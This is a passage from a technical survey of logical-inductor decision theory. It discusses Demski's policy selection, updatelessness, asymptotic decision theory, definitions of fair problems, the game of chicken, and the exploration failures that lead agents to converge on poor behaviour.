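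### Policy selection

Policy selection, from Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, relies on this kind of ignorance. Its early stage f(n) grows slowly, for instance like log n, and each policy is a program that takes the inductor's prices at stage n and returns an action. On problem n, the agent does the following:

1. It runs the inductor to stage m = f(n).
2. For each policy p, it computes 𝔼ₘ[U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p]. This is the payoff the early inductor expects on some problem x with f(x) = m, given that the agent uses p there.
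3. It selects the policy with the highest expected payoff, except at moments the early inductor cannot predict, when it selects a policy at random.
4. It runs the inductor to stage n and takes the action that the policy returns.

Policy selection learns the payoffs of other policies by occasionally trying them at random, whereas AvDT must be given the payoffs of strategies the agent doesn't follow. This exploration is enough to make the agent take the 10 in the choice between 5 and 10, but Demski thinks policy selection fails on Troll Bridge, a problem where exploring has bad consequences.

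Policy selection also removes AvDT's restriction to a finite list, because the set of policies can grow with n, though it has to grow slowly. If the agent compares too many policies whose estimates are still rough, it will tend to choose one whose value the inductor overestimates. Demski argues that a trader could profit from this by betting against all the policies near the top, and that this would correct the estimates if the set grew slowly enough for the trader to keep up. He expects that such a growth rate exists but does not work it out.

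In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays when the outcome depends on digits that the early inductor can't compute. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor runs the inductor to some stage g(n) before n, and fills the closed box in proportion to its probability that the agent will take only that box. If f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can simulate how the agent selects its policy and respond to it.

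For example, let f(n) be the base-2 logarithm of n and g(n) the square root of n. On problem 1,000,000, the agent selects its policy at about stage 20, the predictor makes its forecast at stage 1,000, and the agent acts at stage 1,000,000. If the inductor's estimates are sensible by stage 20, the expected payoff is about 1,000,000 dollars for the policy of taking only the closed box and about 1,000 dollars for the policy of taking both. If f(n) were larger than g(n), the agent could already know what was in the closed box when it selected its policy, and would take both boxes. Demski describes the early inductor as playing the role of AsDT's embedder, because the prediction is still uncertain at that stage and so can vary with the policy.

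The predictor might instead fill the box only if it assigns at least 95 percent probability to the agent taking just one box. The best policy then takes both boxes slightly less than 5 percent of the time, which adds almost 50 dollars to the expected payoff.

### Does policy selection avoid the sequence?

Demski prefers policy selection to AvDT because it gives updateless behaviour "without an arbitrary placement of the decision problem in a sequence". His formula only partly supports this. The early inductor estimates U(x) for an unspecified x, because n may be so large that the inductor does not yet have prices for statements about it. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm rounded down, stage 10 covers problems 1,024 to 2,047, so the agent judges each policy by its expected payoff on an unspecified problem in that range. If the designer has removed all the odd digits, the early inductor can learn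 that Omega always asks for money and never gives any, and the agent will refuse to pay.

The unspecified x can also change the result in the harvest example. An agent that knows the stretch but not whether n is odd may prefer alternation.

Another of Demski's examples shows that the problem statement also matters. A creator runs an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers. Planting lowers the agent's payoff, but the agent prefers it to never having existed. A policy-selection agent will plant if it selects its policy before it knows that it exists, because its estimates then include worlds in which the creator didn't run it. But a designer might reasonably give the inductor axioms about the agent, or sensory data, from the start. The agent could then infer that it exists too early for this solution to work.

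### How early is early enough

The designer also has to choose f. Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on how to make this choice. The agent should select its policy after its beliefs have become sensible and before it learns the facts it ought to disregard, but there is no general rule for finding that moment.

In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, he asks how many primality tests an agent should apply when Omega's offer depends on whether a large number is prime. The number of tests can reverse the decision. Suppose the number is close to 10^100 and has neither 2 nor 3 as a factor. Omega asks for 100 dollars if the number is composite, and gives 10,000 if it is prime and the agent would have paid had it been composite. About one number in 230 of this size is prime, so an agent that commits before any test expects to lose 56 dollars by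 paying. If it first checks that the number is odd, the chance of a prime doubles and the expected loss falls to 12 dollars. If it also checks for divisibility by 3, it expects to gain 32 dollars. If it then finds a larger factor, it knows that paying would lose 100 dollars.

A slower-growing f covers easier questions, but it can greatly delay the point at which the agent starts selecting sensible policies. Suppose the inductor's beliefs become sensible at stage 1,000. If f(n) is the square root of n, the agent selects sensible policies from problem 1,000,000 on. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, it does so only from problem 2^1000 on, a number with 302 digits. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that pays on easy questions has to take "crazier possibilities" seriously.

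The difference between the theories is clearest when Omega uses the same even digit on every problem. An AvDT agent refuses from the second problem at the latest, because paying has averaged −100 from the start. A UDT agent whose prior gives the digit a 50% chance of being even pays forever. A policy-selection agent stops paying once the early inductor has computed the digit. If that takes 100 stages, the agent stops at problem 10,000 when the inductor's stage is the square root of the problem number, and at about problem 10^30 when it is the base-2 logarithm.

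Richard Ngo suggested an extra stage, in which the inductor at f(f(n)) decides how to use the inductor at f(n), which decides how to use stage n. Martín Soto replied that this gives more protection against harmful knowledge but also leads to sillier decisions, because the first choice comes even earlier. He considered the general problem unsolvable because, to know exactly which facts to disregard, an agent must either have already thought about them or have started with a lucky prior.

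At an early stage, an inductor may also know too little to judge how hard a question is. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* analyses counterfactual mugging for an agent that searches only short proofs. The predictor can search longer proofs, but the coin's value takes a proof too long for either of them. The agent pays, but only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. As far as it can tell, the predictor might find a proof that settles the coin and makes it reward every agent, including those that refuse. The agent's short proofs are too weak to rule this out, so it can't see why paying matters. Demski replied that a logical inductor doesn't need a proof, because it can guess from experience that a question is hard. This answers the objection only if f(n) is late enough for the inductor to have had that experience.

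### Later work on updatelessness

Demski was more pessimistic in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019). He pointed out that an agent that selects its policy early needs beliefs that at least reflect how poor they are, which logical induction does not guarantee. Ignorance also makes coordination harder, because agents that each set aside what they know have no reason to end up with the same view of the possibilities. Two UDT agents that each want to commit first are in "a race to make the most uninformed decision". He still favoured updatelessness about empirical facts such as coin tosses, but it no longer seemed to him to make sense for logical uncertainty. He was uncomfortable with treating the two so differently.

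An updateless agent can still use what it learns. In a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such an agent should never need to remain ignorant of anything. Soto agreed, and added that the agent can make its action depend on later information whenever its prior favours doing so, which policy selection also allows.

The inductor might also decide how long to think. In *UDT1.01*, a series of posts from 2024, Diffractor reports that under certain assumptions logical inductors come to expect better results from thinking longer before deciding. A later choice can respond to observations that an earlier plan didn't cover. Diffractor adds that "all the interesting philosophy" is in the assumptions. These assumptions presumably exclude counterfactual mugging, where an agent that waits until it knows the digit and then refuses to pay gives up 4,950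 dollars by its own early estimate.

Since 2023, several posts have explored a compromise called *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which lets an agent revise some of its probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. Demski made a concrete proposal in *Geometric UDT* (2025). The designer divides the prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a negotiation. If the negotiation fails, the agent follows the policy that a fully updating agent would choose. Otherwise, it follows the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over this fallback (the Nash bargaining solution). Demski shows that this is equivalent to using UDT with a "fair" prior in place of the agent's honest one.

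In counterfactual mugging, with "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" as the hypotheses, the fallback is to refuse. The agent keeps to it because paying would gain 10,000 dollars under one hypothesis but lose 100 under the other. If Omega instead makes two offers about the same digit, asking for money in one if the digit is even and in the other if it is odd, the agent pays. Being willing to pay in both gains it 9,900 dollars under either hypothesis. The result depends on how the designer divides the prior into hypotheses. If a single hypothesis covers both parities, the agent reasons like any UDT agent and pays even when there is only one offer.

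One argument for updatelessness is that other agents would want to modify themselves before facing a problem like counterfactual mugging. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which several versions of UDT would not want to modify themselves. According to an unsigned note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the paper's theorem assumes logical omniscience. The note proposes weakening another of the theorem's assumptions, allowing it to fail by some amount on individual problems as long as the running average of these failures tends to zero.

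In a later essay, *Coherent Care*, Demski counts it as a drawback of UDT that someone has to supply the agent with a prior, because the decision problem doesn't provide one. He lists as an open question which mathematical truths the prior should already include.

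## What the agent must do as well as

Even on a fixed sequence of problems, "as good as the best strategy" means little unless we specify which strategies the agent must match and on which class of problems. For any agent, someone can write a problem that gives a payoff to every program except that one. The supporters of AsDT therefore had to define which problems were fair, and their definition changed between 2016 and 2018.

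In *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, agent A dominates strategy B on embedder E if

lim sup [(E₁(B) − E₁(A)) + … + (Eₙ(B) − Eₙ(A))] / n ≤ 0.

This is the average standard with the signs reversed, although AsDT chooses by the present payoff. The passage Diffractor quotes from the 2016 proof instead compares expected payoffs on single problems.

### Problems that single out one theory

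The 2016 paper called a problem fair if all agents that choose the same action get the same result. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a forum post by the user drnickbone, had already shown that this definition excludes too few problems. TDT is timeless decision theory, an earlier theory whose agents choose as if they were also choosing for every copy of themselves. A problem in which Omega leaves a box empty for anyone who runs TDT is unfair. But Omega can get much the same effect by simulating a TDT agent beforehand and filling the boxes according to what the simulated agent does. The payoff then depends only on which box the real agent takes, so the problem is fair by the 2016 definition.

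Diffractor's version, the evil problem, has a plain box and a shiny box, and the agent may take one. Omega predicts which box a particular theory would choose and puts 1,000 dollars in the other. The shiny box is itself worth 10 dollars to the agent. Suppose Omega predicts SADT, the part of AsDT that copies the best strategy for a known embedder. The payoffs are then:

| | Omega expects SADT to take plain | Omega expects SADT to take shiny |
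|---|---|---|
| Take the plain box | 0 | 1,000 |
| Take the shiny box | 1,010 | 10 |

Suppose SADT's list contains only "always take plain" and "always take shiny", and the inductor gives probability p to SADT taking the shiny box. "Always take plain" then has an expected payoff of 1,000p dollars, and "always take shiny" has 1,000(1 − p) + 10. If p is above 0.505, the plain box looks better, so SADT takes it and the inductor lowers p. If p is below 0.505, the reverse happens. So p settles at 0.505, where each fixed choice averages 505 dollars. SADT always takes the box without the 1,000 dollars, so it gets only the 10 dollars for taking the shiny box, and averages 0.505 × 10 = 5.05 dollars.

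Diffractor's figures of 50.25 percent, 502.5 dollars and 5.025 dollars appear to be a mistake. At 50.25 percent, the shiny box would have an expected payoff of 507.5 dollars and the plain box 502.5, so SADT would not be indifferent. Either way, SADT loses about 500 dollars per problem compared with each strategy on its list, and the loss never shrinks. Its estimates are still correct, since the box it leaves does contain the money.

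Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved a related result about reinforcement learners that estimate the value of each action from rewards. If such a learner converges to a policy, every action the policy takes is optimal given that the learner follows that policy. In the evil problem, the only such policy is to take the shiny box 50.5 percent of the time.

AvDT does no better if Omega predicts an AvDT agent instead. The two fixed choices always yield a total of 1,010 dollars, so their averages also total 1,010. The agent follows one choice until the other's average is more than ε higher, and meanwhile Omega puts the money in the box the agent isn't taking. With ε = 10, each choice's average ends up swinging between about 500 and 510 dollars forever, while the agent averages about 5. Demski's theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes these averages have limits.

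A program that runs SADT and takes the other box does even better, averaging about 1,005 dollars. SADT could not copy this program, because each would have to run the other to learn its action. A theorem that covered every computable rival would therefore be false, even with a single embedder.

### Whose fault the loss is

Some commenters on drnickbone's post thought the problem only appeared fair, because every other agent knows that it isn't the one Omega simulated, whereas the TDT agent has to allow that it might be. A variant of TDT might therefore try to tell itself apart from the simulated agent and choose as the other agents do. One participant worried that such variants would also stop cooperating with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Another thought this avoidable, and imagined two copies of TDT, Alice and Bob, whose code differs only in a comment giving their names. If Omega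 simulated Alice, Bob can read Alice's code, see the difference and choose as the other agents do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each sees a program identical to itself except for the name, so they are in the same situation and can still cooperate. But Omega could simulate Bob next time, so each variant would still have a problem on which the others do better.

Another commenter distinguished between winning as much as one can and winning the most of all possible agents. SADT's regret in the evil problem depends heavily on which standard is used. If Omega predicts SADT's choice even when "always take shiny" is choosing, "always take shiny" averages 505 dollars and SADT's regret is 499.95. If Omega predicts whoever is choosing, "always take shiny" gets 10 dollars every time and SADT's regret is 4.95. An SADT agent could not have earned the 505 dollars by changing its behaviour, since Omega would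 have predicted the change.

Randomising helps if Omega can predict only the odds. Suppose the agent takes the shiny box with probability 0.505, and Omega makes a separate random draw with the same odds and treats the result as the agent's choice. The agent then averages 505 dollars, as much as either fixed choice would earn. But *Problematic Problems for TDT* also contains a problem in which a randomising TDT agent still does worse than other agents. Omega puts a million dollars in whichever of ten boxes a simulated TDT agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie. According to drnickbone, the TDT agent does best by choosing each box with equal probability. The money is then in box 1, so the TDT agent wins it a tenth of the time, while any other agent can work out where it is and win every time.

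### Equal payoffs from different actions

The 2016 paper's claim that SADT dominates every strategy on its list also fails on a problem with no hostile predictor. The proof sorts the strategies into classes by limiting payoff, and SADT does end up mixing only strategies from the best class. The next step in the proof, that SADT's distribution over actions converges to that of the first strategy in the class, doesn't follow because strategies with the same payoff may take different actions.

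Diffractor's counterexample is a matching game. The agent has to make the same move as an opponent who chooses between two moves with the same probabilities as the agent, but draws separately. "Always make move 1" and "always make move 2" both receive 1 every time. The 2016 version of SADT uses a continuous maximum, which gives equal weight to strategies with equal estimates, so it makes each move half the time. For an agent that makes move 1 with probability q, the chance of a match is

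q² + (1 − q)²,

which is lowest at q = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. SADT therefore does half as well as either of the strategies it is mixing. The result is the same however small the tolerance in the continuous maximum is.

The first person to comment on Diffractor's write-up accepted the correction and wrote that it showed "we weren't checking decision theory arguments with enough rigor". After checking further, the commenter doubted that the evil problem applied to the original theory, because the 2016 theorem concerned the limit of the agent's behaviour as ε shrinks to zero. That limit may not be computable, so an embedder might be unable to contain the agent and punish it. Diffractor agreed that the evil problem did not apply, but argued that this was because the original agents could output probability distributions. The commenter thought the limit in ε would have been enough to avoid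 the problem even without randomising.

Diffractor then quoted the step from equal payoffs to equal behaviour, and the commenter agreed that it was an error. Diffractor had called the theorem wrong "and not in a fixable way", but the commenter thought something like it might still be true. The matching game disproves the theorem as stated, but not every similar rule fails in it. For example, an agent that copied the first strategy on its list whose estimate was close to the best would always make the same move and receive 1.

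### Regret-free problems

Since the old definition of fairness admits evil problems, Diffractor proposed another. Write S(E) for an SADT agent that chooses the best strategy for embedder E. An embedder E is regret-free if, for every embedder F,

lim inf (𝔼ₙ[Eₙ(S(E))] − 𝔼ₙ[Eₙ(S(F))]) ≥ 0.

On a regret-free problem, an SADT agent does at least as well in the limit with the correct model as with any other. The definition of regret-free compares expected payoffs on each problem separately, whereas dominance compares averages of actual payoffs. The write-up therefore uses a form of the raw standard to decide which problems are fair, and the average standard to decide which agents do well on them.

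The evil problem against SADT is not regret-free. An agent using an embedder F that rewards only the plain box takes that box every time and averages 505 dollars, while the agent with the correct model averages 5.05. If the embedder instead puts the chosen action into both the agent's choice and Omega's prediction, every agent gets 0 from the plain box and 10 from the shiny one. SADT then takes the shiny box, and the problem is regret-free. On this view, it is fair for Omega to punish whoever is choosing, but not to punish one named theory.

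SADT dominates the strategies on its list almost trivially, because the definition of a fair problem already assumes the success that the theorem was supposed to prove. For each strategy on the list, some embedder rewards exactly what that strategy does, and S(F) for that embedder copies the strategy. If the problem is regret-free, then by definition SADT does at least as well in expectation as each of these strategies.

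Diffractor found the definition inadequate for a different reason. It protects only SADT, so a problem that punishes a rival theory by name can still be regret-free. One could replace SADT in the definition with whatever agent is being assessed, but then ordinary problems could count as unfair to a bad agent. Suppose an agent always picks the action its model ranks lowest. Offered 5 or 10 dollars, it takes the 5 if its model is correct and the 10 if its model swaps the amounts. It would do better with a false model, so the choice is unfair to it under the relative definition.

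### The game of chicken

AsDT also has to learn which embedder to use, and the longest dispute about it concerned this step. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can go straight or swerve. The 2018 write-up gives a driver 0.8 for swerving, 1 for going straight while the other swerves, and 0 for a crash. Demski had argued in *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* that two AsDT agents would crash. He considered three embedders, each of which takes the strategy under consideration as player 1:

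| Embedder | Player 2 | Payoff for "always go straight" |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | The same strategy | 0 |
| Spoofer | An AsDT agent that models player 1 as this strategy | 1 |
| Delusion | An AsDT agent that models player 1 as another AsDT agent | Depends on how often AsDT swerves |

Demski argued that all three embedders pass AsDT's check against reality, because putting AsDT into any of them produces a game between two AsDT agents. AsDT then picks the embedder with the highest payoff, the spoofer, in which player 2 swerves when facing someone who always goes straight. The real player 2 reasons the same way, so both go straight. Demski described each agent as thinking that it moves first.

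Diffractor rejected the argument because it used the name ADT for two different agents. The spoofer's player 2 has only one embedder, in which it faces the strategy under consideration, while the real player 2 chooses among all three. Suppose AsDT eventually went straight every time. In the spoofer, player 2 would learn to swerve and AsDT would receive 1, but in reality AsDT would keep crashing and receive 0, so the spoofer would fail the check. The other two embedders favour swerving, so AsDT would swerve, which contradicts the assumption.

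The commenter replied with a different embedder, in which player 2 is the same AsDT agent, with the same ε, and knows which program it is facing. When AsDT itself is player 1, the simulated game is provably the same as the real one, so the inductor assigns both the same expected payoff and the embedder passes the check. If player 1 is instead a simple program that always goes straight, player 2 recognises it and swerves. AsDT sees that this program gets a payoff of 1, copies it, and crashes into player 2, which is doing the same. The commenter said Diffractor's mistake was to embed actions instead of agents. Two programs may both always go straight and still get different payoffs, because player 2 can tell them apart.

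Diffractor pointed out that the original theory required embedders to be continuous, so programs that came to act alike had to get almost the same payoff. The commenter agreed that this excluded the new embedder, and concluded that the answer might depend on whether AsDT considers discontinuous embedders. In the 2018 version, an embedder receives only an action, so it can't treat two programs differently when they do the same thing. Neither version therefore allows the embedder that Demski's crash requires.

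AsDT still does badly at chicken, as Diffractor found with only the copy and delusion embedders on the list. The agent may swerve, go straight, or use a random number generator in the environment to swerve 90 percent of the time. Under the copy embedder, a strategy that swerves with probability p has an expected payoff of

0.8p + (1 − p)p = 1.8p − p²,

which is highest at p = 0.9, where it equals 0.81. But if AsDT predictably plays this way, its opponent also swerves nine times in ten, and the delusion embedder gives 0.9 for going straight. AsDT then switches to the delusion embedder. If it predictably used that one, the probability of swerving would settle at 0.8, where both actions yield 0.8. The copy embedder's 0.81 would then be higher, so AsDT would switch back.

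The inductor therefore never learns to predict which embedder AsDT will use. Diffractor describes a stable outcome in which AsDT uses the copy embedder 90 percent of the time and the delusion embedder 10 percent. Both players are the same program, so they use the same embedder on any given problem. Each has an expected payoff of 0.81 when they use the copy embedder, but both go straight and crash when they use the delusion embedder. AsDT averages 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, which is 0.081 less than an SADT agent with the copy embedder would get.

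### The October 2018 theorem

Diffractor had conjectured that AsDT would dominate S(E) for every embedder E that kept passing the check, if all the embedders on the list were regret-free. In *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (25 October 2018), Diffractor reported that the game of chicken is a counterexample and proved a regret theorem for a modified agent.

The title refers to two standard theories. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action by what it would bring about, and evidential decision theory (EDT) by what the agent would expect on learning that it had taken the action. These evaluations differ for the delusion embedder. Putting "go straight" into it gives 0.81, because the opponent swerves 81 percent of the time. But when the agent uses the delusion embedder, its opponent uses it too and they crash, so the payoff conditional on using it is 0.

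The modified agent A makes two checks. One compares the embedder with reality separately for each embedder F that the agent might pick:

Σ_F ℙₙ(A picks F) · |𝔼ₙ[Eₙ(A) | A picks F] − 𝔼ₙ[Uₙ | A picks F]| < δₙ.

Both embedders in the chicken example pass this check, because each reproduces the real game when the agent itself is put in. The other check requires CDT and EDT to agree about an embedder that the agent is likely to pick. In the notation used here, it is

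ℙₙ(A picks E) · |𝔼ₙ[Eₙ(S(E))] − 𝔼ₙ[Eₙ(A) | A picks E]| < δₙ.

For the delusion embedder, the left side is 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081, so the inequality fails once δₙ is below 0.081. The agent then has to use the embedder less and less as δₙ shrinks, and the agent's payoff rises towards 0.81.

The probability in front protects the agent from unreliable estimates about choices it almost never makes. Without it, a rich trader could bet that the payoff would be low if the agent picked E. The agent would then avoid E, which would void the bets, so the trader could repeat this forever without losing money.

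The theorem assumes that some embedder E on the list meets four conditions:

1. The average gap between the agent's expected and actual payoffs tends to zero.
2. The average gap between the expected and actual payoffs of S(E) on E tends to zero.
3. E passes the check against reality in the limit.
4. E passes the check that CDT and EDT agree in the limit.

The agent's average regret relative to S(E) then has an upper limit of at most zero. Diffractor considers the condition on S(E) less plausible than the other condition about gaps, because the agent may get little feedback on what S(E) would have earned. If payoffs come in clusters, as with the groups of statements about remote digits, the average gap may never converge.

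The proof first deals with expected payoffs on single problems. Suppose the agent's expected payoff fell short of S(E)'s by some fixed amount infinitely often. In the limit, the agent's expected payoff is the average of its payoffs conditional on each embedder it might pick, weighted by how likely it is to pick that embedder. Embedders with tiny probabilities hardly affect this average. If the inductor kept giving a substantial probability to the agent picking an embedder that clearly fails a check, a trader could profit by betting against that choice.

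The remaining embedders are those that the agent might well pick and that pass both checks. When the agent picks such an embedder F, its real payoff is close to the payoff that F gives for the agent, which is close to the payoff that F gives for S(F). The agent picks the embedder F with the highest payoff for S(F), and E is also available, so that payoff can't be much below what E gives for S(E). The weighted average therefore can't be much below what E gives for S(E) either, which contradicts the supposed shortfall.

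The argument establishes something like the raw standard for expected payoffs. Averages appear only in the last step, which uses the first two conditions to get from expected payoffs to actual ones.

Diffractor could not extend the proof to a list of embedders that grows over time. The checks allow small errors that add up across the list, so δₙ would have to shrink faster as the list grew. But if δₙ shrinks too fast, the true embedder fails the checks too. Diffractor knew of no bound on how fast the true embedder's gap shrinks, and said the rate might be "uncomputably slow".

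### Matching an agent that takes both boxes

The post's only comment is presumably by Demski, since its writer claims the argument for CDT=EDT as their own. The commenter objects to the comparison with S(E) because matching S(E) is worthwhile only if no agent can do better, and other agents might. They point out that S(E) takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem as long as the predictor can't foresee the agent's exploration.

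Agent Simulates Predictor shows how much money this can cost the agent. Suppose the list again contains one embedder that changes the prediction with the strategy and another that fixes the prediction at p, the inductor's probability that the agent will take only the closed box. The first embedder gives 1,000,000 dollars for "always take only the closed box". But if we put in the agent itself and it happens to use this embedder, it gets only 1,000,000p dollars. The agreement check therefore rejects the first embedder as δₙ shrinks, unless p is very close to 1 or the agent hardly ever uses that embedder.

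If p is very close to 1, the fixed-prediction embedder gives a higher payoff, and that payoff is for taking both boxes. It also passes both checks, so the agent starts taking both boxes and p falls. The agent can settle only near p = 0, where it gets about 1,000 dollars per problem. With the same list under the old check, it could have averaged about 999,001 dollars. The October theorem still applies with the fixed-prediction embedder as E, since S(E) takes both boxes and also gets about 1,000 dollars.

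The commenter knew of no example in which the modified agent did better than LIDT. If LIDT's estimates of what each action yields were themselves an embedder, they would always pass both checks. Any other embedder the agent used would have to agree with LIDT's estimates about its own recommended action and could disagree only about actions it ranked lower, so the agent would gain nothing by using it. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* had already raised the possibility that any repair for chicken would stop AsDT from solving Agent Simulates Predictor, although Demski doubted the particular analysis behind this conclusion.

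The agreement check also assumes implementability, which means roughly that an agent can carry out a randomised strategy without the environment interfering. Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, identifies this as the hardest assumption of his argument to accept. The comment notes that LIDT can do quite poorly where this assumption fails, as in Troll Bridge.

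The commenter preferred to measure the agent's loss against other agents in general, as in the original write-up of AsDT. An agent that gets 1,000 dollars in Agent Simulates Predictor would then fail, because "always take only the closed box" gets about 1,000,000. But the evil problem would again count against SADT, which loses about 500 dollars there to each strategy on its own list, so this comparison still needs a definition of fairness that excludes such problems.

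## How an agent can converge on the wrong behaviour

An agent's actions, payoffs and estimates can all converge while it earns half of what it could. This usually happens because the agent sees only the payoffs of the actions it takes, so a wrong belief about an action it avoids can last forever. Trying that action occasionally often corrects the belief, but on some problems the trial gives misleading evidence.

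### The trader who never loses on the 10

In the choice between 5 and 10 in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, the payoff Uₙ is a tenth of the agent's output Aₙ, so the 5 yields 0.5 and the 10 yields 1. On problem n, the agent takes the 5 if

𝔼ₙ[Uₙ | Aₙ = 5] > 𝔼ₙ[Uₙ | Aₙ = 10]

and takes the 10 otherwise. Each side is the payoff the inductor expects given that action. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor with which this agent converges to taking the 5.

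In his construction, one trader starts with most of the money in the market and makes conditional bets, which are void if their condition is false. The trader bets that the payoff will be about 0.5 if the agent takes the 5, and about 0 if the agent takes the 10. The other traders are too poor to move the prices much, so the agent expects more from the 5 and takes it. The bet about the 5 was accurate and the bet about the 10 is void, so the trader has lost nothing and can make the same bets on the next problem.

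The trader can make such bets with ordinary shares. For instance, it can sell, at a price near 0, a share that pays Uₙ if the agent takes the 10 and 0 if it takes the 5. The trader never has to pay as long as the agent takes the 5. If the agent took the 10 even once, the trader would owe 1 for each share it had sold on that problem.

The market still satisfies the definition of a logical inductor, because nobody can profit from its mistake. The agent receives 0.5 every time, which is exactly what it expects. The agent fails both the raw and the average standards against "always take the 10".

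In a comment on the post, the researcher Sam Eisenstat explained that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so one often has to assume a worst case such as this rich trader. When another commenter suggested making the market treat every action as at least slightly likely, Eisenstat replied that the trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the 10 sometimes. He also noted that proofs can solve this example. The agent can prove that the 10 yields 1, so an inductor that gives proven statements probability 1 and respects simple logic will value the 10 correctly. But the example stands for problems in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions yield and has to learn from experience.

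### Acting against one's own predictions

One repair is exploration. Garrabrant gives a version in which the agent uses the inductor's probabilities to act unpredictably. For a fixed ε above zero, it does the following on problem n:

1. If ℙₙ(Aₙ = 5) < ε, it takes the 5.
2. If ℙₙ(Aₙ = 10) < ε, it takes the 10.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected payoff.

Whenever the inductor's probability that the agent takes the 10 gets close to zero, the agent takes it, and the rich trader has to pay. If ε is 0.01 and the trader sells one share per problem, it loses about one dollar every hundred problems and earns almost nothing in between, so it eventually runs out of money. After that, the agent prefers the 10. The lower limit of the fraction of problems on which the agent takes the 5 is at most ε.

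If the agent takes the 5 on one problem in a hundred, it averages 0.995, within 0.005 of "always take the 10", but its payoff on individual problems keeps falling to 0.5. Exploring loses little here because the worse action still yields 0.5. Garrabrant points out that taking a bad action with probability ε could be disastrous for an agent that makes many different decisions.

He considers it a larger problem that the agent now has two ways to take the same action, by preference or by exploring, and that these can have different consequences. To show this, he changes the payoff to

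Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 · ℙₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000.

The agent still gets more for taking the 10, but it gets a much larger reward if the inductor predicts that it will take the 5. In the limit, an agent that always took the 5 would earn 105 thousandths, while one that always took the 10 would earn only 10 thousandths.

The exploring agent ends up near the lower figure. The inductor can't foresee when the agent will explore, so its prediction is the same whether or not the agent explores on a given problem. If the agent usually takes the 10, an exploratory 5 earns 5 thousandths less than the 10 would have. The agent therefore learns that the 5 is worse, and with ε = 0.01 it earns about 11 thousandths per problem. It correctly estimates what an unexpected 5 yields, but it never finds out what it would earn by taking the 5 habitually.

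This is the difficulty in Agent Simulates Predictor, and it also arises between agents. Suppose an exploring agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an equally powerful agent that tries to imitate it, and both start by cooperating. When the first agent explores by defecting, its opponent fails to predict this and cooperates, so the first agent gets a higher payoff. It learns to defect, and its opponent learns to predict this and defects too. A predictor strong enough to foresee the exploration would remove the difficulty, because an exploratory 5 would then earn the large reward.

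### Exploring less and less often

The average payoff lost to ordinary exploration goes to zero if the agent explores on a set of problems with density zero. Suppose it explores on problem n with probability 1/n. The expected number of explorations among the first n problems is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows without bound but only like the logarithm of n, reaching about 14 after a million problems. With a rate of 1/2ⁿ, the expected total would be only one exploration, and a misleading trader could still have influence after exploration ended.

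As with the tests in the Simplified Adversarial Offer, spacing out the explorations lets the agent meet the standard for average payoffs against "always take the 10", but not the standard for raw payoffs. A proof is still needed that the agent explores infinitely often on the problems where a misleading trader bets.

The post *a difficulty with density zero exploration* describes how the obvious proof can fail. Suppose the agent explored only finitely often, while the inductor's probability for "the agent explores on problem n" stayed close to 1/n. A trader that sold one share in each of these statements would collect 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which has no upper bound, but would pay out only finitely many times. This would exploit the inductor, which is impossible.

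The argument assumes that the trader soon learns whether each exploration happened. If the delay keeps growing, the trader accumulates unsettled shares, each of which might cost it a dollar, so its possible losses have no bound. It could wait for each share to settle before selling the next, but if it then sells only on problems 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it collects at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which is 2. With a fixed exploration rate ε, the trader can wait and its total still grows without bound, because every sale brings in another ε.

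A later update to the post withdraws the worry for cases where a suitably computable function bounds the delay. The agent then gets good feedback on some subsequence of problems, and the update argues that the agent explores infinitely often on that subsequence. As the powers of two show, this happens only if the exploration rates along the subsequence also add up to infinity.

An agent may explore infinitely often and still not learn to behave well. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* describes a coin game that resembles Death in Damascus, a problem in which Death predicts which city a traveller will flee to and waits there. An agent and a much stronger opponent each choose heads or tails, and the agent wants the choices to differ. The opponent can simulate the agent to find out which action it values most, but can't foresee when it will explore. Suppose the agent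 receives 1 if the choices differ, 0.01 if both are heads and 0 if both are tails.

If the agent plays heads by preference, the opponent matches it and the agent receives 0.01. When the agent explores by playing tails, it surprises the opponent and receives 1. Tails now looks better, so the agent starts playing it by preference, but the opponent foresees this and the agent receives 0. The agent's estimate for tails falls until it is about the same as for heads. This happens when about 1 in 100 plays of tails surprises the opponent, which makes the average payoff of tails 0.01.

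Explorations have density zero, so plays of tails do too, even though there are a hundred times as many of them. The agent therefore plays heads almost always and averages 0.01, despite trying both actions infinitely often and estimating both correctly. If it could choose at random in a way the opponent couldn't foresee, it would average about 0.5.

The post's main result excludes this game by assuming "no subjective dependencies", meaning that in the limit an agent's beliefs about its opponent's move don't depend on its own move. The coin game violates this assumption because the opponent is almost certain to play heads given that the agent plays heads, but about 99 percent likely to play tails given that the agent plays tails. Under the assumption, logical inductors that play each other repeatedly approach correlated equilibria, which are patterns of joint play in which no player, knowing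 its own move, expects to gain by making a different one. A commenter asked whether anyone had shown that the assumption holds in non-trivial cases, such as between identical players.

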